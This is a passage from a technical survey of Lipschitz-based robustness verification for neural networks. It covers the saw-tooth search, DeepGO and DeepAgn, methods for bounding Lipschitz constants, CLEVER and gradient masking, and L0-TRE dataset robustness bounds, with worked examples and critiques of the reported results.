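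The conclusion is still correct, and it follows from the lengths of the gaps. Until the method stops, the upper bound u exceeds the lower bound l by more than ε. The next query splits the gap whose low point is l. The margin at both ends of this gap is at least u, since u is the smallest margin found so far. A tent side that falls from u or higher to l with slope K covers a horizontal distance of at least (u − l)/K, which is more than ε/K. Every new query is therefore more than ε/K away from all earlier ones.

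An interval of length b − a has room for only so many points at this spacing. If N is their number, then

N < K(b − a)/ε + 1.

The method therefore stops for every positive ε. Since the true minimum always lies between l and u, both bounds converge to it. Bouttier and colleagues prove the same minimum spacing for any number of dimensions.

The saw-tooth method's worst-case query count is within about a factor of two of the best possible. The hardest case is a flat margin, where every query returns the same value. The margin could still dip between queries by up to K times the distance to the nearest one, so a verifier needs a query within ε/K of every point to exclude dips deeper than ε. Each query covers a stretch of length 2ε/K, so every method needs at least K(b − a)/(2ε) queries, and an evenly spaced grid achieves about that number. With K = 4, an interval of length 1 and ε = 0.05, the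 grid needs 40 queries. The saw-tooth method, which repeatedly halves the gaps between queries, needs 65.

*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) distinguishes finding a near-optimal point from certifying that it is near-optimal, which is also the difference between an attack and a proof. A flat function is the hardest to certify because, although any single query finds its minimum, certifying that minimum takes a full grid.

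The method saves queries when the margin varies. According to a result from 1991 by Hansen, Jaumard and Lu, which Bouttier and colleagues restate, the number of queries in one dimension is at most proportional to

∫ dx / (w(x) − w_min + ε),

where w_min is the minimum margin. Inputs with a margin far above the minimum add little to the integral, because a single tall tent covers a wide stretch around them. Suppose that the margin on the unit interval is V-shaped with slope 2 and its lowest point in the middle, while the verifier knows only that K = 4 is a valid limit. The full formula then allows at most 31 queries for ε = 0.05 and at most 53 for ε = 0.005. A flat margin would need at least 40 and 400.

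A verifier that only has to prove robustness can stop even earlier, as soon as the lower bound is positive. If the minimum margin is m, this happens at the latest when the two bounds are less than m apart, so m replaces ε in the query count. With K = 4, a flat margin of 0.9 takes five queries and a flat margin of 0.01 takes at least 200. Verification therefore takes more queries for inputs near a decision boundary than for inputs that the network classifies by a wide margin.

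### From one pixel to several

With several pixels, the tents become cones. The next query should still go to the lowest point of the upper surface they form, but finding this point is now a hard problem. Bouttier and colleagues relate it to computing a Voronoi diagram, which divides space according to the nearest of a set of points. Computing the diagram takes time exponential in the number of dimensions.

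Bachoc and colleagues analyse a simpler alternative. It cuts the input space into boxes, queries the centre of each box, and subtracts K times the size of the box from the result to get a lower bound. It then splits the box with the lowest bound. For n queries, the computation outside the network takes on the order of n log n time. In d dimensions, the number of queries is at most proportional to the integral above with the denominator raised to the power d. They also prove that no certified method can do much better if K is somewhat larger than the function's exact Lipschitz constant, as it nearly always is in practice.

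DeepGO takes a different route and nests one-dimensional searches inside each other. For two pixels, it rewrites the minimum margin as the minimum over x₁ of

φ(x₁) = min over x₂ of w(x₁, x₂).

An outer search runs the saw-tooth method on φ. To compute each value of φ, it fixes x₁ and runs an inner search over x₂. With three pixels, the inner search contains another search, and each further pixel adds another level.

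The outer search needs a Lipschitz constant for φ, and K is one. Suppose x₂ = y gives the lowest margin for some x₁. If x₁ moves by a distance t while x₂ stays at y, the margin rises by at most Kt, so the minimum at the new position is at most φ(x₁) + Kt. The same argument from the new position back to x₁ shows that φ falls by at most Kt. The query counts of the levels multiply, so 40 queries per level means 1,600 queries for two pixels.

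An inner search also stops at a tolerance, so the values it passes to the outer search are slightly wrong. If it returns the lowest margin it found, that value may be up to e above the true φ. The outer saw-tooth may then be up to e too high, so the verifier has to subtract e from the lower bound. If the three values in the worked example came from inner searches with e = 0.02, the lower bound would fall from 0.05 to 0.03 and the proof would still hold. With e = 0.1, it would fall to −0.05 and the verifier would have to continue.

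The outer search still stops despite these errors, because the spacing argument uses only the values the search received. When it stops with tolerance ε, the true minimum is at most ε + e below the lowest margin found. Ruan and colleagues derive the same sum for the error in each direction. The total error thus grows linearly with the number of levels, up to nε for n levels with tolerance ε each. A verifier can avoid the correction by passing each inner search's lower bound outwards instead of the lowest margin found. The outer lower bound is then valid, though it may be looser.

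Strict nesting wastes queries because it finishes each inner search even when the outer position looks unpromising. Ruan and colleagues therefore describe an adaptive version that keeps all the one-dimensional searches open and makes its next query in the most promising one.

### Safety and output range as one problem

The method works for any function w with a known Lipschitz constant, not only the margin. Ruan and colleagues state the general reachability problem as finding the lowest and highest values of o(f(x)) over a box of inputs, where f is the network and o is a function of its outputs. If f and o both have Lipschitz constants, the product of those constants is a valid Lipschitz constant for o(f(x)). The saw-tooth method finds the lowest value directly and the highest by minimising −o(f(x)). Because o(f(x)) is continuous and a box is connected, o(f(x)) also takes every value in between.

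If o is the confidence of one class, the result is that class's output range. If o is the margin, the sign of its lowest value determines whether the network is safe. Ruan and colleagues reverse the sign and use the largest lead of any other class over the original one. The margin is a difference of two scores, so if each score has constant K, the margin has a constant of at most 2K, which doubles the worst-case number of queries in one dimension.

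A sound verdict has to allow for the error tolerance. If the lowest margin found is 0.03 and the error may reach 0.05, the true minimum could be negative. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge an error of 2ε in the safety decision, but they still compare the computed bound with zero.

They also rank networks and inputs by the width of the reachable range, counting a narrower range as more robust. This can mislead, because a confidence that stays between 45% and 55% has a narrower range than one between 70% and 100%, but only the wider range guarantees that the decision never changes.

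### What DeepGO achieved in 2018

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with two white-box tools on networks with one output and two inputs, each ranging from 0 to 10. The first tool was Reluplex, the solver from the previous section. It returns only yes or no, so they would have to call it repeatedly to narrow down a range. The second was SHERLOCK, from *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017), which works only on ReLU networks. To find the highest output, SHERLOCK follows the gradient upward from a starting point until it reaches some value v. It then uses a mixed-integer solver to check whether any input gives v + δ or more. If none does, v + δ is an upper bound within δ of the true maximum. Otherwise, SHERLOCK resumes climbing from the input the solver found.

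| Hidden layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timed out | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timed out | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timed out | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timed out | 15.1 s |

Ruan and colleagues calculate that DeepGO was on average 36 times as fast as SHERLOCK. The last two networks account for almost all of that average. On the other four, DeepGO was 1.4 to 4.8 times as fast.

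Even these ratios are only a rough indication, because Ruan and colleagues ran only DeepGO and copied the other times from the paper by Dutta and colleagues. DeepGO was at a disadvantage because it ran on a notebook, while Dutta and colleagues had used a workstation with 23 processor cores. But Ruan and colleagues also trained their own six networks on the earlier paper's data, so the tools probably did not analyse the same weights. The weights affect both tools' running times, SHERLOCK's through its solver and DeepGO's through K.

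The more reliable finding is that DeepGO's running time did not consistently increase with the number of neurons. The network with 1,000 neurons took 1.8 seconds, less than either network with 500. This fits the theory, in which the number of queries depends on K, the tolerance and the number of inputs, though each query takes longer on a larger network. Two inputs are close to the best case for such a method. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, Ruan and colleagues report times similar to those of a branch-and-bound verifier from 2017 and better than those of Reluplex. They again took the other tools' times from an earlier paper.

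In their second experiment, Ruan and colleagues used seven convolutional networks with 5 to 19 layers, trained on MNIST handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The networks classified 95% to 99% of the test images correctly. The researchers chose 20 images, two per digit, and picked four groups of eight pixels by hand. Each pixel in a group could take any value from black to white while the other 188 stayed fixed, so the image could change drastically, but only within the chosen group. An L0 ball of radius 8 would also let an attacker choose which eight pixels to change, from about 47 trillion possible sets.

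In one example, a five-layer network recognised a 0 with 99.95% confidence. DeepGO calculated that changes to one of the four groups could move this confidence only between 74.36% and 99.98%. Confidences add up to 100%, so no other digit could exceed 25.64%, and Ruan and colleagues conclude that the decision is guaranteed to be safe.

Whether this result proves the network safe depends on the error. The paper shows the image at the lower end of the range, so 74.36% appears to be a confidence that DeepGO actually found, and the true minimum may be lower. Safety requires a minimum above 50%. The paper sets ε to 0.05 but doesn't state whether this is the total error or the tolerance of each of the eight nested searches. A total error of 0.05 would leave a minimum of about 69%, which is enough. Eight errors of 0.05 could add up to 0.4 and leave only 34%, which would not prove safety. The guarantee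 also requires a valid Lipschitz constant K, but DeepGO can adjust K during the run based on the slopes it has observed.

Unsafe results need no such assumptions, because the adversarial image is the evidence. For a picture of a 9, changes to another group of eight pixels reduced the 19-layer network's confidence in the 9 to 1.8%, and it read the digit as an 8. Changes to the same pixels never reduced another network's confidence below 94.2%, though this figure is subject to the same doubts about the error. None of the seven networks was safe for every image and group. Ruan and colleagues suggest that networks of moderate depth with well-chosen layers are safer than very shallow or very deep ones, but seven networks are weak evidence for that.

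### DeepAgn and recurrent networks

*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* introduced DeepAgn in 2023. It uses the same saw-tooth bound and nesting, and needs only the network's confidence values. One of its two additions is a search for the maximum safe radius. DeepAgn computes reachable ranges at a given radius and uses binary search to find the radius at which the range of the original class meets that of a target class.

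Comparing two separate ranges can be too cautious when there are more than two classes. Suppose classes A and B have confidences of 40% and 30% at one input, and 55% and 42% at another. The ranges overlap, since A falls to 40% and B rises to 42%, but A leads at both inputs. A binary search on the lowest margin avoids this problem because the margin compares both classes at the same input.

The other addition is the extension to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one frame at a time and carry a hidden state from each frame to the next. For a fixed sequence length, the loop unrolls into an ordinary feedforward network with one block per frame. Later frames enter at later layers, so the proof adds units that copy them forward until they are needed. Every layer then has a Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, and so does the whole network. Only the proof needs the unrolling, since DeepAgn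 just queries the network. The constant may still be too large to be useful. For example, if each of 28 steps can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.5, the factors multiply to about 85,000.

Two case studies show the range of networks that DeepAgn accepts. One uses a convolutional network that assigns one-second audio clips to 35 categories. Each clip has 8,000 values, and DeepAgn changed seven of them. The paper reports an exact maximum safe radius of 0.1591 but also describes the network as safe at a radius of 0.2, which is a contradiction if both figures refer to the same clip and distance measure.

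The other network reads words from scanned documents. It combines convolutional layers with LSTM layers, a recurrent design in which gates control what the hidden state keeps. DeepAgn changed six pixels per image. In one case, a change of 0.464 made the network read the third letter of a name as "I" with a confidence of 25.97%, just ahead of "L" with 25.96%. This near-tie shows that the altered image lies almost exactly on a decision boundary, but only the Lipschitz bound establishes that no boundary is closer to the original image.

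For a comparison on recurrent networks, the paper uses POPQORN, a white-box verifier from Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*. It works with linear bounds much as CROWN does, and extends them to the gates of recurrent networks. The networks in the comparison read MNIST digits as sequences of frames. The average radii, along with those of adversarial examples from a standard attack, were:

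| Network | Attack | DeepAgn | POPQORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent, 7 frames, 64 hidden units | 0.843 | 0.523 | 0.020 |
| Plain recurrent, 4 frames, 32 hidden units | 0.842 | 0.619 | 0.018 |
| LSTM, 4 frames, 32 hidden units | 0.621 | 0.322 | 0.008 |
| LSTM, 7 frames, 64 hidden units | 0.713 | 0.402 | 0.019 |

DeepAgn's radii are 20 to 40 times as large as POPQORN's. Some difference is expected, because POPQORN returns a certified lower bound on the maximum safe radius, while DeepAgn searches for the radius itself. But the two tools may not have covered the same changes. POPQORN's standard form lets every frame vary at once, each within its own ball, so all 784 pixels of a digit may change. DeepAgn treats a change to n pixels as an n-dimensional search, and the DeepAgn paper reports that the time grows exponentially with n. DeepAgn could not have searched 784 dimensions in the few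 minutes it took per network, so it must have varied only a few pixels. The paper does not state which pixels the tools varied in this comparison, or which distance measure it used.

The number of pixels allowed to change could by itself explain the gap. If a linear classifier has a margin of 2 that falls by 1 for each unit of change in any pixel, its exact maximum safe radius in L-infinity is 0.5 when four pixels may change and 0.0026 when all 784 may change. Even a perfect verifier would therefore report radii that differ by a factor of nearly 200. The radii in the table are comparable only if both tools varied the same pixels. Ko and colleagues explain that their method can also certify changes to only some of the frames, so a fair test was possible.

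The running times have the same problem, although they show how differently the two tools scale. In a separate test with 64 hidden units, DeepAgn took 254 seconds on plain recurrent networks with 4 frames and 314 seconds with 56 frames. POPQORN took 1.3 seconds with 4 frames and 12 seconds with 14, and returned no valid number with 28 or more. On LSTMs the times were closer. DeepAgn took between 251 and 512 seconds, and POPQORN took between 308 and 557.

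## Where does the Lipschitz constant come from, and what if it is wrong?

Every proof by the saw-tooth method depends on the Lipschitz constant K. If K is larger than necessary, the proof is still valid but takes more queries. If K is too small, the tents can rise above the true margin, and the lower bound may be false. A verifier can compute K from the network's weights, which gives a valid constant if the method is sound, but often one that is far too large. It can also estimate K from the outputs it has seen, which may give a value closer to the true one but may also give one that is too small.

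### Multiplying the layers

Lipschitz constants multiply when one function feeds into the next, and this gives the simplest valid K for a network. In L2, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1, so the product of the spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

The two-unit network from the section on white-box tools computes z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + 2x₂, applies ReLUs to get h₁ and h₂, and outputs the margin y = h₁ − h₂ + 2. Its first layer stretches the direction (1, 1) most, by a factor of 3. The second layer, which takes the difference h₁ − h₂, has a norm of √2, so the product of the two factors is 4.24.

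The exact constant is the length of the longest gradient. With both ReLUs on, the gradient is (1, −1), of length 1.41. With only h₁ on, it is (2, 1), and with only h₂ on, it is (−1, −2), both of length 2.24. With both off, it is zero. The exact constant is therefore 2.24, and the product is almost twice as large. When both ReLUs are on, the input direction that the first layer amplifies most changes h₁ and h₂ equally, and the second layer cancels equal changes.

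Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, identify this misalignment between layers as one cause of the looseness, and it compounds with depth. In an idealised case, where each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random, they calculate that the product gains a surplus factor of about π at every activation layer. With five linear layers, it is about 100 times too large. They also trained networks with two inputs, few enough for a fine grid search to find a good approximation of the true constant:

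| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

SeqLip, an improved method, accounts for the misalignment between neighbouring layers but still overestimates the last constant by a factor of more than 100. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 36 million.

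An excess this large can make the saw-tooth method useless. Suppose the margin is flat, the tolerance is 0.05 and one pixel varies from 0 to 1. A verifier then needs at least 171 queries with K = 17.1 and about 192,000 with K = 19,248.

Computing the exact constant is feasible only for small networks, because each on/off pattern of the ReLUs can have its own gradient. Scaman and Virmaux prove that the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, by showing that finding the steepest on/off pattern includes a known hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube.

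A developer can also design the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known in advance. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review ways to keep weight matrices orthogonal during training. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, so its constant is exactly 1. If every layer applies an orthogonal matrix and then a ReLU, K = 1 is valid for the whole network at any depth.

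### Semidefinite bounds

The product treats each activation as an arbitrary function with a constant of 1. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, use the fact that the slope of a ReLU, sigmoid or tanh is also never negative. Suppose that two network inputs differ by Δx, that the input of hidden unit i differs by Δzᵢ, and that its output differs by Δhᵢ. Then Δhᵢ has the same sign as Δzᵢ (or is zero) and is no larger, so

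Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0.

Their method, LipSDP, looks for the smallest number ρ for which there are non-negative multipliers tᵢ such that

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² − 2 Σ tᵢ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0

for all values of Δx and Δh. In a real network the sum is never negative, so ‖Δy‖² is at most ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a valid Lipschitz constant. The left-hand side is a quadratic expression, so the condition says that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers handle well at moderate sizes. For the two-unit network, the best multipliers are both 1.125 and ρ is 5.0625. This gives K = 2.25, less than 1% above the exact constant.

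The computation becomes slow as networks grow. With one multiplier per neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. They also bounded a network with 50,000 hidden neurons in about 12 minutes, but they had to split it into five-layer pieces and multiply the pieces' constants, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

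They proposed a more accurate variant that also links pairs of neurons, but it is unsound. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a counterexample in which this variant accepts an arbitrarily small constant for a function shaped like a cosine. The variant wrongly assumes that if the inputs of two neurons change by the same amount, their outputs do too. For example, if one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's from −2 to −1, the first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0. The versions with one multiplier per neuron or per layer do not make this assumption.

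Later work has mostly tried to make the valid versions faster. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which saves time without loosening the bound. *ECLipsE* (2024) works through the network layer by layer. One of its two algorithms solves a small semidefinite program at each step, and the other, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a formula instead.

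Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, show that this formula fixes a scale factor c at 1, although any c between 0 and 2 gives a valid bound. For the two-unit network, the bound as a function of c is

K = √(162 / (c(18 − c))).

It falls as c rises, so c = 1 is a poor choice here. The next table compares the methods on this network. Its last column gives the L2 radius that each constant certifies at the input (0, 0), where the margin is 2. Moving a distance r lowers the margin by at most Kr, so the decision cannot change within a distance of 2/K.

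| Method | K | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 4.24 | 0.47 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 3.09 | 0.65 |
| Syed and Hu's version, c = 1.9 | 2.30 | 0.87 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 2.25 | 0.89 |
| Exact constant | 2.24 | 0.89 |

On trained networks the gain over ECLipsE-Fast was smaller. For a three-layer digit classifier with 100 neurons per layer, Syed and Hu reduced the bound from 18.79 to 17.32. They tried several formulas, and the best one differed between networks. All are valid and quick to compute, so a verifier can run them all and keep the lowest bound.

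The trade-off between speed and tightness remains in 2026. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that ECLipsE-Fast is typically looser than ECLipsE. It also describes EP-LipSDP, which preserves LipSDP's optimal bound by turning the problem into an optimisation over eigenvalues. *ECLipsE* is also limited in the architectures it supports, since it can treat a convolutional layer only as a much larger fully connected one and leaves residual networks to future work.

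These constants usually describe the whole list of scores. Fazlyab and colleagues show that if the list has constant L, the margin has a constant of at most √2 · L. This is lower than the bound of 2K that applies when only the constant K of each separate score is known. With L = 17.32, a margin of 5 certifies an L2 radius of about 0.2.

The certified radius also depends on the distance measure. An L2 Lipschitz constant applies directly to a search that changes one pixel. If all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image may change by up to d, the L2 distance can reach 28d, so the certified L-infinity radius is 1/28 of the L2 radius.

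### Local constants

So far K has been a global constant, valid for every pair of inputs. Verification only requires it to hold on the perturbation set, where a much smaller constant can be valid. In the two-unit network, both ReLUs stay on within a distance of 1.34 from the input (1, 1), so the local constant there is 1.41. Dividing the margin of 2 by this constant gives a radius of 1.41, which is the true maximum safe radius, but the constant is valid only up to 1.34, so the certified radius is 1.34. The global constant certifies 0.89.

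The verifier has to recompute a local constant for each perturbation set and determine which units can switch on or off inside that set. White-box verifiers need the same information. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) extends the semidefinite approach to local constants of ReLU networks.

A local constant does not always help. At (0, 0), all four on/off patterns meet, so the local constant equals the global one however small the ball is. The certified radius there is 0.89, but the true one is 1.49. The Lipschitz bound allows for the margin falling at its steepest rate all the way to the decision boundary, which can't happen in this network. With only h₂ on, the margin falls fastest in the direction (1, 2), but moving that way from (0, 0) switches h₁ on, which slows the fall.

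### Sigmoid, softmax and attention

DeepGO's theory also multiplies layer constants, and two of the constants that Ruan and colleagues print do not match the standard derivatives. For a sigmoid layer with weights W, they give ½‖W‖. The derivative of the sigmoid s is s(1 − s), which is at most ¼, so the constant is ¼‖W‖. Luo and colleagues confirm this value and point out that Scaman and Virmaux used 1 instead of ¼. Both larger values are safe, but they make K larger than necessary. With five sigmoid layers, using ½ instead of ¼ makes K 32 times as large.

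The softmax error is more serious. Softmax turns scores x₁, x₂ and so on into confidences p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The derivative of pᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with respect to its own score and −pᵢpⱼ with respect to another score xⱼ. Ruan and colleagues write these formulas with the scores in place of the confidences, and arrive at the constant

sup (|xᵢ| + |xᵢxⱼ|).

If all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the printed constant is 0.11. But with two classes and equal scores, each confidence is ½ and changes at a rate of ¼ per unit of its score. The printed constant is therefore too small, and a proof that uses it may be false. For large scores, the constant is too large. In DeepGO's example of a handwritten 0, the score of the correct class reached 13.4, which makes the printed constant at least 193. Luo and colleagues prove that the correct L2 constant for softmax is ½, regardless of the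 scores.

Standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer takes a list of tokens, vectors that represent words or image patches. It scores each pair of tokens by multiplying them, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and replaces each token with a weighted average of all tokens.

The simplest case has two tokens that are single numbers, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = t, with all weight matrices equal to 1. Both scores for the first token are then zero, so both weights are ½ and the output is t/2. If x₁ rises by a small amount s, the two scores differ by about st, which moves about st/4 of the weight to the second token. The tokens are a distance t apart, so this moves the output by about st²/4. The direct contribution of x₁ adds s/2. The slope is therefore

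½ + t²/4,

which is 25.5 for t = 10 and about 2,500 for t = 100. No constant covers all values of t.

A Lipschitz constant exists if the inputs are bounded. When both tokens lie between −B and B, the slope of the first output with respect to x₁ is at most 1 + 1.5B², which is 2.5 for B = 1 and 151 for B = 10. Pixel values are bounded, and the usual layers turn bounded inputs into bounded outputs, so an image Transformer has a finite constant on valid images. That constant may be very large, because earlier layers can enlarge the tokens and each attention layer's constant grows with the square of their size. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* leaves Transformers to future work.

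### Computed constants need the weights

Every constant so far comes from the weights, so a verifier that uses one is not fully black-box, even if it only queries the network afterwards. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that DeepGO assumes some knowledge of the network, but the DeepAgn paper lists confidence values as the only access that DeepGO and DeepAgn need, which is correct only if they estimate K. A developer could compute K and give an auditor only that number, but the auditor would have to trust it.

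DeepGO's experiments on digits probably also used estimated constants. For a ten-layer convolutional digit classifier, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product of 4.5 million. A margin between two confidences is at most 1, so a single tent can prove safety over a stretch of at most 2/K. With K at 4.5 million, proving safety for just one pixel would take more than a million queries, and DeepGO searched eight pixels at once on networks with up to 19 layers.

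### Estimating K from the steepest slope

DeepGO and DeepAgn use the same rule. After each query, they compute the slope between every pair of neighbouring queries, take the steepest, and multiply it by a factor η above 1:

K = η · max |w(yⱼ) − w(yⱼ₋₁)| / |yⱼ − yⱼ₋₁|.

(GeoRobust, a verifier for changes such as rotations, also relies on a slope estimate.)

The worked example in the previous section had margins of 1.0 at x = 0, 0.9 at x = 0.45 and 1.4 at x = 1. The slopes between neighbours are 0.22 and 0.91. Multiplying the larger slope by η = 1.5 gives the estimate K = 1.36, which puts the low points of the two gaps at 0.64 and 0.78. The verifier would report 0.64 as a lower bound on the margin. If the true constant is 4, the margin may fall to 0.05. If it is 6, the three queries guarantee only a margin of at least −0.5, so the network may not be robust.

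The rule can fail even sooner, because it also determines which points the search queries. After the first two queries, the only slope is 0.4, so K is 0.6 and the lower bound is 0.9. The smallest margin found so far is 1.0, so a search with a tolerance of 0.1 would stop there, although a function with a Lipschitz constant of 4 may still fall to −0.8. If both ends had returned the same margin, the estimated constant would have been zero.

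Ruan and colleagues argue that updating K does not prevent convergence. As the queries multiply, the steepest observed slope approaches the true maximum, and the factor η then lifts K above it. This argument holds if the queries eventually come close together everywhere. But a search with a positive tolerance stops after finitely many queries, and even an endless search may never revisit the stretch that matters.

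Suppose that, in the example, the margin falls linearly from 1.0 at x = 0 to 0.76 at x = 0.28, then rises linearly to 0.9 at x = 0.45. Neither slope is steeper than 0.91, so K stays at 1.36. The lowest low point to the left of 0.45 never rises above 0.76, while the low point between 0.45 and 1 is 0.78. The search therefore always returns to the left side and never queries between 0.45 and 1, where the margin could be negative.

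Nested searches add to the risk. The correction for inner errors assumes that each inner search is accurate to within its tolerance. If an inner search uses a Lipschitz constant that is too small to decide when to stop, it can miss the minimum by much more than that tolerance and pass a wrong value to the outer search.

The DeepAgn paper tests different values of the Lipschitz constant K. With K = 0.1, DeepAgn returned a false safe radius. With K of 1 or more, it found what the paper calls the exact maximum safe radius, and larger constants only increased the number of iterations. This agrees with the theory but gives no guidance for another network, because a user who can only send queries can't tell whether a chosen K is above the threshold. Repeating the run with a larger K is still a useful check because a different answer means the first one was wrong, although getting the same answer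 doesn't rule out a narrower dip.

With query access alone, DeepAgn can therefore give a deterministic guarantee only if someone supplies a valid Lipschitz constant K. If K comes from the slope rule instead, DeepAgn's "safe" verdicts are estimates.

### CLEVER and gradient masking

In 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced CLEVER, which estimates a local constant from random gradients. It draws many batches of points from a ball around the input, computes the gradient of the margin at each point, and records the longest gradient in each batch. The longest gradient in a sample is usually shorter than the longest in the ball. CLEVER corrects for this with extreme value theory, the statistics of sample maxima. When a quantity has a finite upper limit, the maxima of large batches often follow a known type of distribution that ends at that limit. CLEVER fits this distribution to the recorded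 maxima, uses its end point as K, and divides the margin by K to get a radius.

Fazlyab and colleagues note that CLEVER scales well but does not guarantee an upper bound on the constant. It would work well on the two-unit network, because if x₁ and x₂ vary between −1 and 1, a quarter of all points have the longest gradient, and even a small sample would almost certainly include one. A larger network can have a small, steep region that every sample misses, so the sampled maxima would not reflect it. CLEVER also needs gradients, which someone with only query access would have to approximate with extra queries.

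Ian Goodfellow objected that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the safe radius. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are tiny or useless at most points even though its output changes over longer distances. For example, a network might first round each pixel to the nearest eighth. Its output then changes only in jumps and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so sampled gradients suggest that nothing can change the decision.

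A staircase has jumps and therefore no Lipschitz constant, so this example lies outside the method's assumptions. The same thing can happen to a network that satisfies them. If each of the eight jumps per pixel becomes a ramp one millionth wide, the network has a finite constant, but 1,000 random values of that pixel will miss all eight ramps about 99% of the time. DeepGO's slope rule is less vulnerable to this problem because the line between two distant queries spans the steps and gives their average slope. That average can still be far below the true constant.

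The CLEVER team replied with an extension for networks that apply a step such as rounding to their inputs. The extended method keeps the rounding when it computes outputs but replaces it with a smooth function when it computes gradients. This handles gradient masking caused by a known step, but the result is still an estimate rather than a bound, and an auditor with only query access may not know that there is a step to replace.

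### Certificates when K is unknown

The theory of error certificates still requires the Lipschitz constant K. Bachoc and colleagues take K as known, and their guarantees hold for every function with that constant.

If K is unknown, no method can always stop with a valid certificate, because the cone-shaped dip from the first section can lie between the queries and make any reported lower bound false. A valid certificate requires a number for K, and knowing that one exists is not enough. The factor η in the slope rule provides this number only if we assume that the margin is nowhere more than η times as steep as the steepest slope between two queries.

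A black-box verifier can still report exactly how much its queries prove. In one dimension, the low point between neighbouring queries y₁ < y₂ is positive if

K < (w(y₁) + w(y₂)) / (y₂ − y₁).

The proof holds for any Lipschitz constant K below the smallest such limit over all gaps. In the worked example, the limits are 1.9/0.45 = 4.22 and 2.3/0.55 = 4.18, so the three queries prove robustness for every K below 4.18. The observed slopes show that K is at least 0.91, but the queries give no upper bound on it. If a developer can prove from the weights that K is at most 4, the proof is complete. If the only available bound is a product of norms that comes to thousands, the verifier needs thousands of queries for this one pixel.

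## How are anytime lower and upper bounds on dataset robustness computed?

The saw-tooth method works on pixels chosen in advance. A sticker or a speck of mud can land anywhere on a traffic sign, so it is often more useful to know how many pixels anywhere in the image can change before the network changes its decision. In 2018, Ruan and colleagues released L0-TRE, a tool that bounds this number for each image and averages it over a test set. In the version they published in 2019, they call the tool DeepTRE and use L0's other name, the Hamming distance.

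Each changed pixel may take any value from black to white. Ruan and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly all of 349 participants still recognised an image when the distortion covered less than 5.61% of its pixels, or 44 pixels of an MNIST digit.

### The average and its range

In L0 the maximum safe radius is a whole number. If an attacker has to change at least three pixels to change the decision, the radius is 2. Dataset robustness is the average of these radii over N test images:

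R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N.

After each round, L0-TRE has a lower and an upper bound on every image's radius. The dataset robustness R lies between the average lower bound l and the average upper bound u. The tool reports the midpoint, (l + u)/2, as its estimate and half the gap, (u − l)/2, as the maximum error. For example, if a dataset has two images, one with a radius between 1 and 2 and the other with a radius between 2 and 6, then R lies between 1.5 and 4, and the estimate is 2.75 ± 1.25. Only the range is guaranteed, because R is no more likely to be near the midpoint than near either end.

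The average radius can be high even if some images have a radius of 0. For example, the average is 2 when half of the images have a radius of 0 and the other half have a radius of 4. The average therefore doesn't show the worst case in a set of inputs, although the 2019 paper describes dataset robustness as capturing it. Wu (2020), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, uses the average only as an empirical indication of robustness. The average provides no guarantee for images outside the test set.

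### One round of L0-TRE

In round t, the tool goes through every set of t pixels. It cannot try infinitely many values, so it uses a grid. With a step of ε, each pixel takes 1/ε values, and a set of t pixels requires (1/ε)ᵗ altered images. From these the tool picks the image x′ with the lowest confidence in the original class. The loss of confidence is the sensitivity of the set T:

S(T) = c(x) − min c(x′),

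where x is the original image and c is the confidence in its original class. The tool then ranks all sets of t pixels by sensitivity.

To update the lower bound, L0-TRE checks whether the network still assigns the original class to the altered image of the most sensitive set. If it does, the lower bound rises to t. If not, altering t pixels is enough to change the decision. Since the previous round found no such change with t − 1 pixels, the maximum safe radius is t − 1 and the search for this image ends.

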